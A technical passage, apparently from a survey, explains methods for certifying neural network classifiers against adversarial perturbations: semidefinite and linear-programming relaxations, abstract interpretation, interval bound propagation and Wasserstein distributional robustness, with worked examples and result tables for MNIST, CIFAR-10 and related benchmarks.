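Solving a semidefinite program after every update of the weights would be far too slow. Raghunathan and colleagues used the dual problem instead, which approaches the same optimum from above. Let M be the matrix of coefficients, so that the bound is ε/4 times the largest possible value of ⟨M, P⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. Choose any non-negative number q_i for each of the D vectors. Then

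⟨M, P⟩ = ⟨M − diag(q), P⟩ + Σ q_i P_ii ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(q)) + Σ q_i

Here diag(q) is the matrix with the q_i on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if every eigenvalue is negative. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. The inequality holds because the diagonal entries of P are at most 1, so their sum is at most D.

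The bound holds for every choice of q, so a bad choice can make the certificate loose but not false. The small network has five vectors, and with every q_i at zero, the largest eigenvalue is √6 and the bound is 5√6/4, about 3.06, which is too weak for c = 2.5. The best choice sets q_i to 2 for the constant, 3.41 for t1 and 1.41 for each of the other three, which lowers the bound to 2.41. Rounding these values to 2, 3.4 and 1.4 still gives a valid bound of 2.42.

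The training loss adds this bound to the usual classification loss:

total loss = classification loss + Σ over pairs of classes of λ_ij · [ D · λ⁺(M_ij − diag(q_ij)) + Σ max(q_ij, 0) ]

where λ_ij sets the strength of the penalty for classes i and j. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights and the q values together. The expensive part is the largest eigenvalue, which an iterative method can find without computing the others. Ten digits make 45 pairs, and each training step picked one class at random and updated only the nine pairs that included it.

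Some class pairs limited the certificate much more often than others. Raghunathan and colleagues penalized those pairs more heavily, which improved both the certificate and the error under attack. The q values from training gave almost the same certificate as solving the programs fully, so the researchers could track the guarantee as the network learned.

### Results on MNIST

The trained network had 500 hidden units, a clean error of 4.2%, and an error of at most 35% under any L-infinity attack of size 0.1. Projected gradient descent with five random restarts raised its error to about 15% (the paper gives 15% in one place and 16% in another). The network also resisted the Carlini-Wagner attack, although its training had not involved any attack.

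Raghunathan and colleagues trained four more networks with the same layout: one in the ordinary way, one with a Frobenius norm penalty, one with a spectral norm penalty, and one on adversarial examples. The semidefinite bound was tighter than the spectral and Frobenius bounds on all five networks. The two norm penalties did little for robustness. Projected gradient descent caused more errors on those two networks than the certified maximum for any attack on the network trained with the semidefinite bound.

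Projected gradient descent raised the adversarially trained network's error to only 11%, so that network was probably more robust than the certified one, but the semidefinite bound could guarantee almost nothing about it. The bound was useful only for a network trained with it. Wong and Kolter's competing linear-programming method had the same limitation, and each method's bound was nearly useless on the network trained for the other.

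### What limits the method

With two hidden layers, the gradient contains products of slopes from both layers. Multiplying these products by t_i gives cubic terms, which a table of pairwise dot products can't represent. The experiments also used only fully connected networks, while the most robust MNIST classifiers were convolutional.

The bound doesn't depend on the image either. The slopes s_k can take any value, so the program involves only the weights, and its solution is one number for each pair of classes. For a network trained another way, solving the 45 programs took about eight hours in total, and certifying an image after that requires only its margins. But because the same bound applies to every image, it has to allow for the steepest gradient the weights could produce anywhere. At (−3, 0) in the small network, both hidden units stay off throughout the ball of size 1, so the margin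 can't change, yet the bound still subtracts 2.41.

Raghunathan and colleagues thought their results fell far short of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network more because their own network was shallow than because their bound was loose. Their evidence was that the adversarially trained network with the same layout did only slightly better under attack than the certified one. That comparison explains the gap in attack results, but it doesn't show how loose the 35% bound was.

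### The extension to deeper networks

Their own next paper showed that it was very loose. In November, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, dropped the gradient and described the network itself with quadratic constraints. If a is a ReLU's input and z its output, then z = max(0, a) exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z · (z − a) = 0

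The third condition makes z equal to either 0 or a. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) attributes the weakness of linear relaxations to their inability to capture this either-or condition, which a quadratic constraint can express directly. The requirement that a pixel value x stay between l and u also becomes a quadratic constraint, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0.

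The remaining step again replaces numbers with vectors, this time one for every pixel and every hidden unit. Each extra layer adds more constraints of the same kind, so the method extends in principle to networks of any depth. It also needs a range of values for each hidden unit, computed by interval arithmetic. When Raghunathan and colleagues left out those ranges for the intermediate layers, the method failed to certify more than 90% of the images.

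The new program depends on the image. On the small network, its bound on the fall is again 2.41 at (0, 0), but only 0.33 at (−3, 0). Simple interval arithmetic gives the exact answer there, 0, because it shows that both units are off. The new program's advantage over linear relaxations comes from treating hidden units jointly. For a network with d inputs, d hidden units and random weights of ±1, the linear bound on the change in the output is looser than the new program's by a factor that grows at least as fast as √d.

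Raghunathan and colleagues tested three MNIST networks on 1,000 random images at an L-infinity attack size of 0.1. The first row below gives the error under attack, and the others give the share of images that each method failed to certify.

| Method | Trained with the January bound | Trained with a linear-programming bound | Adversarially trained, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 15% | 18% | 9% |
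| New semidefinite bound | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear-programming bound | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| January semidefinite bound | 35% | 93% | Not applicable |

The January network's robust error on these images is therefore between 15% and 20%, and most of the gap between 15% and the earlier bound of 35% came from the looseness of that bound. Exact verification had only narrowed the range to 14–31%. The new bound was tighter than the linear bound even on the network trained for the linear bound.

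The last column matters most because nobody had trained that network for any certificate. Adversarial training had produced real robustness that earlier bounds couldn't certify. However, a stronger attack might succeed on some of the uncertified images, since their margins after the attack averaged 1.2, compared with 4.5 for the certified ones.

Computing the new bound took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, so all 10,000 test images would take nearly six months. Raghunathan and colleagues used the bound only to check networks that were already trained.

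### When the relaxation is exact

The semidefinite answer is exact if the best vectors lie along one line, because they then correspond to ordinary numbers and describe a real attack. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) worked out when this happens for the November relaxation. Zhang studied a modified attack, in which the attacker looks for the smallest L2 change to the input that brings the network's last hidden layer within a distance ρ of a chosen target.

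For a single ReLU with input −1 and target output 1, the relaxation is exact when ρ is below 0.5 or at least 1. For a whole hidden layer, Zhang proved that it is exact when ρ is small enough and the starting point is not too far from the target, or when ρ is so large that no change is needed. With several layers, the relaxation is usually loose. Applying ReLU twice computes the same function as applying it once, but can make an exact relaxation loose. In tests on a convolutional network, the relaxation was exact in every case for one layer, at least at intermediate values of ρ, and in no case for two or more layers.

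Despite these results, the certificate is generally not exact for ordinary attacks on networks with one hidden layer. The ordinary attack problem, in which any wrong class only has to win, is the limit of Zhang's problem as ρ goes to infinity and the target moves away with it. In his experiments, the relaxation of the ordinary attack problem was generally loose, though it could come close. For the small network, for example, the bound is 2.41 and the true answer is 2.

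### Solving the programs at scale

General-purpose solvers take time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of hidden units. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) reused the idea behind the January training method, improving a dual bound step by step using eigenvectors. Each step takes a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network, and memory grows only linearly with the number of units. For two networks not trained for verification, the method raised certified accuracy under L-infinity attacks from 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10. These results are the strongest evidence that semidefinite bounds can certify robustness that a network acquired in some other way.

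Direct semidefinite methods still require too much computation above about 10,000 hidden units, even with special solvers and hardware, according to *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method passes linear bounds through the network, as α,β-CROWN does, and uses a semidefinite argument only to tighten each layer's bound against L2 attacks. This adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite program needs one for every pair of units.

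Chiu and colleagues used their hybrid method to certify 63.5% of 200 images on a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 units, at an L2 attack size of 8/255. The product of spectral norms certified 47.5%, and ordinary linear bounds certified 2.5%. Projected gradient descent attacks succeeded on 27.5% of the images, so no method could have certified more than 72.5%. All the networks were trained to have small Lipschitz bounds, so these figures don't apply to ordinary networks. The hybrid method also gives looser bounds than a full semidefinite program. On a small MNIST network, the full program certified 53% of images in about 18 minutes each, while the hybrid certified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds each.

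*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) uses a single semidefinite program to certify an image against L-infinity attacks. Earlier methods solved one program for each wrong class, which is tolerable for ten digits but not for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The new program includes a variable for each wrong class and finds the most dangerous one. On a CIFAR-100 network it took 35 minutes per image, while two older methods took 20 and 26 hours on the one image they were tried on.

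The method certified 121 of the 139 images that this network classified correctly, but 139 out of 1,000 is poor accuracy, and the attack size was only 0.001. On one of the two MNIST networks, the new program certified 25 of 96 images, fewer than the 41 certified by the older ones. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) seeks a compromise between linear and semidefinite bounds by keeping the quadratic constraints only for selected pairs of variables. Its tightness and speed depend on which pairs the user selects.

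## Training with a linear-programming bound for deeper networks

The January semidefinite method handled only networks with one hidden layer. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) gave a bound for ReLU networks of any depth, including convolutional ones. This method had first appeared in November 2017, two months before the semidefinite one. It relaxes the exact verifier's equations into a linear program, then uses a modified form of backpropagation to bound the program's optimal value without a solver.

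### Boxes and triangles

As an attacker moves an image around its norm ball, the network's scores trace out a set that Wong and Kolter call the adversarial polytope. The network is robust at the image if the correct class has the highest score everywhere in that set. With several layers the set is non-convex and hard to search, so they enclose it in a larger convex set. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the larger set, the network is robust at the image. This check can fail even when the image is safe, because the larger set can include scores that the attacker has no way of producing.

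The crudest enclosure is a box, which interval arithmetic provides. In the two-input network from the start of the report, with an attack of size 1 around (0, 0), it works like this:

1. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2.
2. The ReLUs remove the negative part, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2.
3. The margin is c − h1 − h2, so it is at least c − 4.

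Step 3 allows h1 and h2 to equal 2 at the same time, but h1 equals 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1).

The triangle relaxation keeps some of the link between a unit's input and its output. Suppose the input z lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u. The relaxation allows any output y that satisfies

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

On a graph of y against z, the ReLU is a bent line through (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and the three inequalities describe the triangle with those corners. Allowing the on/off variable in the exact integer program to take fractional values gives the same triangle. Ehlers had already used this triangle in Planet. A unit that is always on or always off needs no triangle, because it is already linear.

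The linear program then minimises the margin over one wrong class. Its variables are the pixels and the values of all the units, and its constraints are the limits of the ball, the network's linear layers and one triangle for each undecided unit.

In the small network l is −2 and u is 2, so the third inequality becomes y ≤ z/2 + 1. For the two hidden units this gives

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1

h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

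Adding the two upper bounds cancels x2, so h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, and the margin is at least c − 3. The program reaches that value at (1, 0), for example, where it allows both units to output 1.5, although their actual output is 1.

With c = 2.5, the box gives a lowest margin of −1.5 and the triangles give −0.5. The true lowest margin is 0.5, so the network is robust, but neither method certifies it. The semidefinite relaxation bounds the fall at 2.41, which is enough to certify the network, because it treats the two units jointly, whereas the triangles relax each unit separately.

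### A backward pass instead of a solver

Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong class would be much too slow for training. Like Raghunathan and colleagues, Wong and Kolter used the dual problem, where any feasible solution gives a valid bound. They showed that their dual looks almost exactly like backpropagation.

Ordinary backpropagation starts from the margin and works back to the pixels. It multiplies the slopes by the weights of each layer, and at each ReLU it multiplies by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. The dual network does the same, except that at an undecided unit it multiplies by u / (u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper edge. The guaranteed margin is then

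(constant terms) + Σ sᵢxᵢ − ε · Σ |sᵢ| − Σ |l| · |t|

where sᵢ is the slope that arrives at pixel i, and the last sum covers the undecided units whose slope t, after the multiplication, is negative. That sum is needed because the triangle's upper edge passes above the ReLU's corner at zero.

For the small network the pass goes like this:

1. The margin has slope −1 with respect to both hidden units.
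2. Both units are undecided and u / (u − l) is ½, so the slopes become −½.
3. The slope is −½ − ½ = −1 for x1 and −½ + ½ = 0 for x2. An attack of size 1 can therefore lower the margin by 1.
4. Each undecided unit costs a further 2 × ½ = 1.
5. The guaranteed margin is c − 1 − 2 = c − 3, the same as the linear program's answer.

When the slope arriving at an undecided unit is positive, the attacker wants a low output, so the bound depends on the lower side of the triangle. Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, so any such α gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter set α to u / (u − l) here too, which makes the whole pass linear. The resulting bound is still valid, though it can be looser than the linear program's.

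### Ranges for the hidden units

This requires l and u for every hidden unit. In the first layer they are exact, as for a linear classifier, because each unit's input is a weighted sum of pixels. For the second layer, Wong and Kolter treat each unit's input as if it were the network's output. They run the same backward calculation through the first layer's triangles, once for the lower bound and once for the upper. These bounds define the second layer's triangles, which are then used to compute the bounds for the third layer.

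Wide ranges in an early layer produce large triangles, which make later ranges wider still. This widening is far worse with boxes (interval arithmetic). Wong and Kolter compared the two methods on a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units and an attack size of 0.05. One of the network's scores could vary only between 1.81 and 1.85, and the triangles gave nearly the same range. Interval arithmetic gave −11.68 to 13.47, a range over 600 times too wide. They concluded that interval bounds were of no particular use for robust classification, but this was shown to be wrong within a year. The triangles also became much looser when they raised the attack size to 0.25, since more units were then undecided.

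### Training on the bound

For each wrong class, the dual network gives a guaranteed margin. Wong and Kolter replace the network's scores with 0 for the correct class and minus the margin for each wrong class, then compute the usual cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores and rises when a wrong class's score increases relative to the correct one's, so the computed loss is at least as large as the loss under the worst attack.

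If the small network has only two classes, its loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). With c = 2.5, the loss is 0.08 at the original input and 0.47 under the worst attack. The certified margin of −0.5 gives an upper bound of 0.97 on the worst-case loss. Training that lowers this bound below 0.47 must also lower the true worst-case loss.

Ordinary gradient descent can minimise this loss, because the whole calculation, including the ranges l and u, is differentiable. On MNIST some runs got stuck when they started at the full attack size of 0.1. Starting at 0.05 and raising the size over the first half of training solved the problem.

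### Results on four datasets

Wong and Kolter used the same network design for all three image datasets: two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 units. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing and is harder. The fourth dataset, human activity recognition, contains smartphone measurements of what a person is doing. For this dataset, they used a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 500 units.

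| Dataset | Attack size (L-infinity) | Training | Clean error | Error under projected gradient descent | Certified limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | On the bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | On the bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity | 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
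| Human activity | 0.05 | On the bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | On the bound | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

(For SVHN, the paper's text gives a slightly worse certified limit, 42.09%.)

On MNIST, no L-infinity attack of size 0.1 can raise the error of Wong and Kolter's network above 5.82%, and exact verification later showed that the true worst-case error is 4.38%. The semidefinite method had only guaranteed an error of at most 35%, but much of that difference comes from the use of different networks. When Wong and Kolter trained the smaller kind of network that Raghunathan and colleagues had used, they got a lower certified error but a higher clean error.

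Training for the certificate reduced accuracy slightly on MNIST and much more on Fashion-MNIST, where clean error more than doubled. The bound also acts as a penalty on the weights, because it subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. After training on MNIST, some convolutional filters were all zeros. This left few undecided units, which made the bound tighter and quicker to compute, but it also left part of the network unused.

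The human activity results show how well a network can adapt to its bound. When Wong and Kolter trained at an attack size of 0.5, the fast gradient sign method caused 67.32% error, close to the certified limit of 67.86%, but the clean error was 47.08%. At an attack size of 1, all three figures were 81.80%, as one would expect if the network gave every input the same label.

### Flagging every adversarial input, with false alarms

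Measuring certified accuracy requires the true labels, which nobody has once a classifier is in use. Wong and Kolter therefore also ran the calculation with the predicted class in place of the correct one. If every guaranteed margin is positive, the network gives the same label to every point within ε of the input. Otherwise the system flags the input as possibly adversarial.

Suppose an attacker changes a correctly classified image by at most ε so that the network misclassifies it. The original image is then within ε of the new one and the network gives it a different label, so the new image can't pass the check. The system therefore flags every adversarial example up to that size, whatever attack produced it. The detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 had no such guarantee.

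The system also flags natural images close to a decision boundary, or for which the bound is too loose. In the table, the MNIST network classifies 98.20% of the test images correctly and certifies 94.18%, so the system flags at least 4.02% of them, and 5.82% if it also flags every image the network misclassifies. On SVHN, it flags between about 20% and 41% of natural images, which would make the detector impractical for most uses.

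An attacker can also cause false alarms. An image's certificate guarantees that nearby points get the same label, but each of those points needs its own certificate to pass the check. A small perturbation could leave the label correct and still make the system reject the image.

### The cost, and why ImageNet was out of reach

Training the MNIST network for 100 passes through the data took about five hours on one graphics processor. Wong and Kolter estimated that this took between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Most of the computation goes into the sums of absolute values in the bound. Backpropagation needs only one vector per image, but the ranges for the hidden units require a separate vector for every input value and another for every undecided unit in the earlier layers.

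This was barely manageable for MNIST, but an ImageNet photograph has hundreds of times as many input values, and a large classifier has many more undecided units. Wong and Kolter called the calculation "completely infeasible" for such data. They suggested compressing the images first, using narrow layers early in the network, or estimating the sums with random projections. They were more optimistic about scaling up their method than about scaling up exact verification, because the computation their method needs grows with the square of the network's size rather than exponentially.

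### Random projections and cascades

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, used random projections to make the amount of computation proportional to the size of the network. The method relies on a property of the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. If each number in a list is multiplied by an independent Cauchy variable and the products are added, the total is also a Cauchy variable, and its typical size is the sum of the absolute values of the list. Wong and colleagues estimate this sum by drawing a few dozen such totals and taking the median of their absolute values. Training then needs only a few dozen random vectors per image, however many pixels the image has.

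Like a CLEVER score, this kind of estimate can't certify anything, so Wong and colleagues used it only for training and computed the exact bound for the finished network. On MNIST, ten random vectors were enough to match the test error of training with the exact bound, and each pass through the data took less than a minute.

Wong and colleagues also extended the dual network to residual networks and other activation functions. On MNIST, a larger network had a certified error of 3.67% at an L-infinity attack size of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a residual network with 107,496 hidden units had a certified error of 46.11% at 2/255 and 78.22% at 8/255. At 8/255, its error on clean images was already 71.33%. Wong and colleagues acknowledged the irony of stopping at CIFAR-10 in a paper with "scaling" in its title.

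The previous best certified error on CIFAR-10 at size 2/255 was 80%, from a March 2018 method by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues. It also bounds the dual problem and works with many activation functions, but it only verifies networks that are already trained. Dvijotham and colleagues later developed a training method that uses a second network to choose good values for the dual variables. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) lists the training method's certified error on MNIST as 4.44% at size 0.1.

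Wong and colleagues reported still lower certified errors for cascades, which are series of networks in which each one trains only on the images that the earlier ones can't certify. At test time, the first network that can certify its own prediction supplies the label. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, a cascade of residual networks reduced the certified error from 46.11% to 36.41% but raised the clean error from 31.72% to 35.93%.

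The cascade figures are less secure than those for single networks. Suppose the first network can't certify an image x, and the second certifies it as "cat". At a nearby point x′, the first network might certify "dog". The cascade then outputs "cat" at x and "dog" at x′, although x counts as certified. The second network's proof guarantees its own prediction throughout the ball, but not that the cascade will use that network at every point in it.

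### Abstract interpretation

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) also arrived at similar bounds in *AI2*, by applying abstract interpretation to neural networks. Abstract interpretation is a theory for proving that a program behaves correctly on a whole set of inputs without running it on each one. The analyst encloses the inputs in a simple shape and works out, for each step of the program, a new shape that must contain every possible result. In *AI2*, the steps are the network's layers, and each type of layer has its own rule for working out the new shape.

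The precision of the analysis depends on the choice of shape. In the small network, the pair (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) can lie anywhere in a diamond with corners at a distance of 2 from the centre. The smallest box that contains the diamond is a square with twice its area. A zonotope, roughly a box that has been stretched, sheared or flattened by a linear map, describes the diamond exactly, so only the ReLUs introduce error. AI2 could use boxes, zonotopes or small collections of them, with each option requiring more computation than the one before.

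Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on 20 networks with up to 53,000 units, including convolutional networks with max-pooling, which they said no earlier sound analyser could handle. AI2 could also handle perturbations other than norm balls. In one example, the attacker could brighten any of the 84 brightest pixels in a picture of an 8. This allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images, but a single zonotope contains them all, and one run of AI2 proved that the network labelled every one as an 8. In another example, AI2 proved that the fast gradient sign method could not fool a defended network on one image with any perturbation size up to 0.3. That proof is much weaker because it covers only one attack, not every image in the ball.

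AI2 only analysed networks that were already trained. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, made the shapes differentiable so that a network could train on them. Their system, DiffAI, trained large networks with certificates. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019) applied it to networks with 34 and 100 layers in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*.

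*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a faster and more precise zonotope method for verifying networks. On a network with 88,500 hidden units, DeepZ verified robustness for 97% of the test images at an L-infinity attack size of 0.1. Unlike Reluplex, it also accounts for floating-point rounding in its own calculations.

### The return of the box

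By October 2018, Gowal and colleagues had the best results on most benchmarks, and they had used boxes. Their method, interval bound propagation, tracks the centre μ and the half-width r of every unit's range. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the new values are

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then applies to both ends of each range. The method adds about two passes through the network, however many pixels or undecided units there are.

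For the last layer, Gowal and colleagues bound the difference between two classes' scores directly, because bounding each score separately would add unnecessary slack. The training loss is

κ · (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores)

Training starts with κ at 1 and the attack size at 0, then gradually lowers κ to ½ and raises the attack size to its target. The target may be larger than the size used in the final test. Without the gradual rise in attack size, training was unstable. DiffAI had already trained on boxes, but Gowal and colleagues credit their better results to this schedule, the treatment of the last layer and a different loss.

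The next table compares certified errors for single networks. Gowal and colleagues measured the times for one pass through the MNIST training images on a small network. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds and adversarial training took 8.5 seconds.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound with random projections (Wong and colleagues) | 3.67% | 46.11% | 78.22% | 2 minutes |
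| Interval bounds (Gowal and colleagues) | 2.23% | 49.98% | 67.96% | 3.5 seconds |

The comparison slightly favours the interval method, because Gowal and colleagues certified their finished networks with an integer-programming verifier, while Wong and colleagues used their own looser bound. When Gowal and colleagues retrained with the linear method on MNIST and used the same verifier, the certified error was 3.01%, still higher than the interval method's 2.23%.

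Because the method needs little computation, Gowal and colleagues could also train a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet, with the photographs reduced to 64×64 pixels. At an attack size of 1/255, its certified error was 93.87%, so the guarantee covered only about 6% of images. Always guessing the same class would give an error of 99.9%. The network misclassified 84.04% of clean images, compared with 51.52% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. The adversarially trained network's error rose to 70.03% under projected gradient descent, so it was probably far more robust, though this was not proved.

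### Why a looser bound can train a better network

Interval bounds are nearly useless on an ordinary network, but a network can be trained to suit them. In the two-input network, the margin can fall by at most 2, but the interval bound on the fall is 4. If a single hidden unit replaces the two, so that the margin is c − ReLU(2 · x1), the margin can still fall by at most 2, and the interval bound is also 2 because there are no longer two units whose ranges it wrongly combines. Training on interval bounds favours weights like these.

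Gowal and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. On their trained MNIST network, interval arithmetic alone gave a certified error of 8.21% at an attack size of 0.3, and the integer-programming verifier lowered it only to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two figures were 68.44% and 67.96%. The gap was wider at 2/255, where the verifier lowered the error from 55.88% to 49.98%. This was also the only comparison in which the linear method beat the interval method.

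Looser bounds also help partly because they take less computation, which leaves more for larger networks and for tuning. But this doesn't explain why tighter bounds can give worse results even on the same network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to how the bounds change as the weights change, because some tight bounds jump. CROWN, a method that passes linear bounds through a network, replaces the lower side of each triangle with a line of slope 0 or slope 1, whichever fits better. If l is −1 and u rises from just below 1 to just above it, the slope switches from 0 to 1, and the lower bound on the output at z = −1 drops from 0 to −1. This jump violates the assumption in gradient descent that a tiny change to the weights has a tiny effect.

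Other tight bounds are continuous but extremely sensitive to the weights. DeepZ's bound is tight, but in the paper's experiments it became highly sensitive very early in training and gave poor training results. Interval bounds are continuous and less sensitive. The best bound for checking a finished network can therefore be a poor one to train on, and many researchers now train with one bound and certify with another.

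Recent methods are designed to recover the accuracy lost in interval training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) presents CC-Dist, which trains a certifiable network partly to imitate an adversarially trained one. Its gains are about as large as those of the best earlier algorithms, but it requires extra computation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) presents a similar method, AD-CERT, and reports the highest certified accuracy for ReLU networks in every setting it tested, though CC-Dist generally keeps higher clean accuracy.

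Neither leads on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the attack size that most tests of adversarial training use. SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, has higher certified accuracy there than AD-CERT. The test images are also still small. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64×64, as regular benchmarks, and its final certificates for them came from a complete verifier running on machines with four H100 graphics processors each.

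## A guarantee about average loss over nearby distributions

Each certificate described so far covers one image and the ball around it. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) instead gives a guarantee about the distribution that the images come from. The attacker may shift the whole distribution by a limited amount, and the guarantee bounds the average loss on the shifted distribution. The method works for networks of any depth, but only if they are smooth and the shifts are small.

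### The cost of moving a distribution

Think of a distribution as a pile of earth, with more earth where inputs are more likely. Turning one pile into another means carrying earth from place to place, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to do it. Sinha and colleagues mostly charge the squared L2 distance for each unit of earth:

W(P, Q) = min over transport plans of E[ ‖Z − Z′‖² ]

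A transport plan pairs points Z from P with points Z′ from Q. Suppose P has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and Q has half at 1 and half at 2. Moving each half one step to the right costs ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1. Leaving the middle half alone and carrying the other from 0 to 2 costs ½ · 4 = 2, so the distance is 1. (Many texts, including lecture slides by Murthy, take a root of this cost before calling it a Wasserstein distance. Sinha and colleagues don't, so their distances are in squared units.)

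Changing a label counts as an infinite distance, so the attacker can only move the images. The budget, ρ, limits the average squared distance they move. With 100 equally likely images and ρ = 0.01, the attacker can move every image by 0.1, or move one image by 1 and leave the other 99 alone. A guarantee at budget ρ therefore covers the average loss under every L2 attack of size √ρ, and under attacks within the budget that move a few images further.

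### Charging the attacker for distance

Ideally, training would find the weights with the lowest average loss on the worst distribution within the budget. That problem is intractable for deep networks, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the budget with a price. The attacker may move the distribution as far as they like but pays γ for each unit of transport cost:

max over P of { E_P[ℓ] − γ · W(P, P₀) }

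Here ℓ is the loss and P₀ is the original distribution. Both the gain and the cost are averages over the mass moved, so the attacker can choose the best destination for each point separately. The maximum is therefore the average, over points z₀ from P₀, of the penalised loss

φ(z₀) = max over z of { ℓ(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖² }

A larger penalty weight γ keeps points closer to where they started, so it corresponds to a smaller attack. Training works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the penalty on distance replaces the projection back into the ball. For each image z₀, Sinha and colleagues ran 15 steps of gradient ascent on ℓ(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖², starting from z₀. The whole procedure took 5 to 10 times as long as training without an attack.

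### Why a smooth loss makes the attack solvable

Take a loss of z²/2 for a single number z, with a starting point of 1 and γ = 1. The attacker maximises

z²/2 − (z − 1)²

The slope of this expression is 2 − z, so it peaks at z = 2. The loss there is 2 and the penalty is 1, so the penalised loss is 1, up from 0.5 at the starting point. At γ = 0.5 the expression simplifies to z − 0.5, which grows without limit, and at smaller γ it grows even faster. The penalised loss therefore has no finite maximum for any γ of 0.5 or less.

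The general rule compares two curvatures. If the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant L, the loss can curve upwards at a rate of at most L in any direction. The penalty γ‖z − z₀‖² curves upwards at a rate of 2γ, so when γ exceeds L/2, the difference between them is strongly concave and has a single peak. In the example L is 1, which gives the threshold of 0.5. (The paper states the condition as γ ≥ L because it assumes only that the cost has a curvature of at least 1, and squared distance has a curvature of 2.)

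When there is only one peak, gradient ascent quickly gets close to it, so the attack used in training finds nearly the worst point for the penalised problem. Projected gradient descent has no such guarantee for a general network. Sinha and colleagues also proved that training approaches a stationary point, where the average gradient is zero, at the usual rate for smooth non-convex problems, though the weights at that point may not be the best ones.

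The argument fails for a ReLU because its slope jumps at zero, so no finite L exists. Suppose the loss is ReLU(z), the starting point is −0.1 and γ = 1. The slope at −0.1 is zero, so gradient ascent never moves and gives a penalised loss of 0. But at z = 0.4 the penalised loss is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. With γ = 3, staying put is correct from −0.1 but not from −0.05, and no value of γ works for every starting point.

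Sinha and colleagues used exponential linear units (ELUs) instead. An ELU returns z when z is positive and exp(z) − 1 when z is negative, so its slope changes without a jump.

### The certificate

The penalised loss gives a bound for any budget. If a distribution P is within ρ of P₀, then ρ − W(P, P₀) is at least zero, so

E_P[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] − γ · W(P, P₀) + γρ ≤ E_P₀[φ] + γρ

In the example, with all the mass at 1 and γ = 1, the bound at ρ = 1 is 1 + 1 = 2. This is exact because moving the mass to 2 uses the whole budget and gives a loss of 2. At ρ = 0.25, the bound is 1.25, while the true worst case is 1.125, at z = 1.5. The certificate holds for every budget ρ, but it is tightest when ρ equals the amount the attacker would use under the penalty γ.

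Nobody knows the true distribution P₀, so the main theorem uses the average over n training examples and adds a term s for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

(worst average loss within ρ of P₀) ≤ γρ + (average of φ over the training examples) + s

A t of 3 gives a probability of 95%. The theorem assumes a bounded loss. It holds for all weights at once, so it applies to the weights that training produces. For a model with d weights whose loss changes at a limited rate as the weights change, s is at most a constant times √(d/n) plus a constant times √(t/n).

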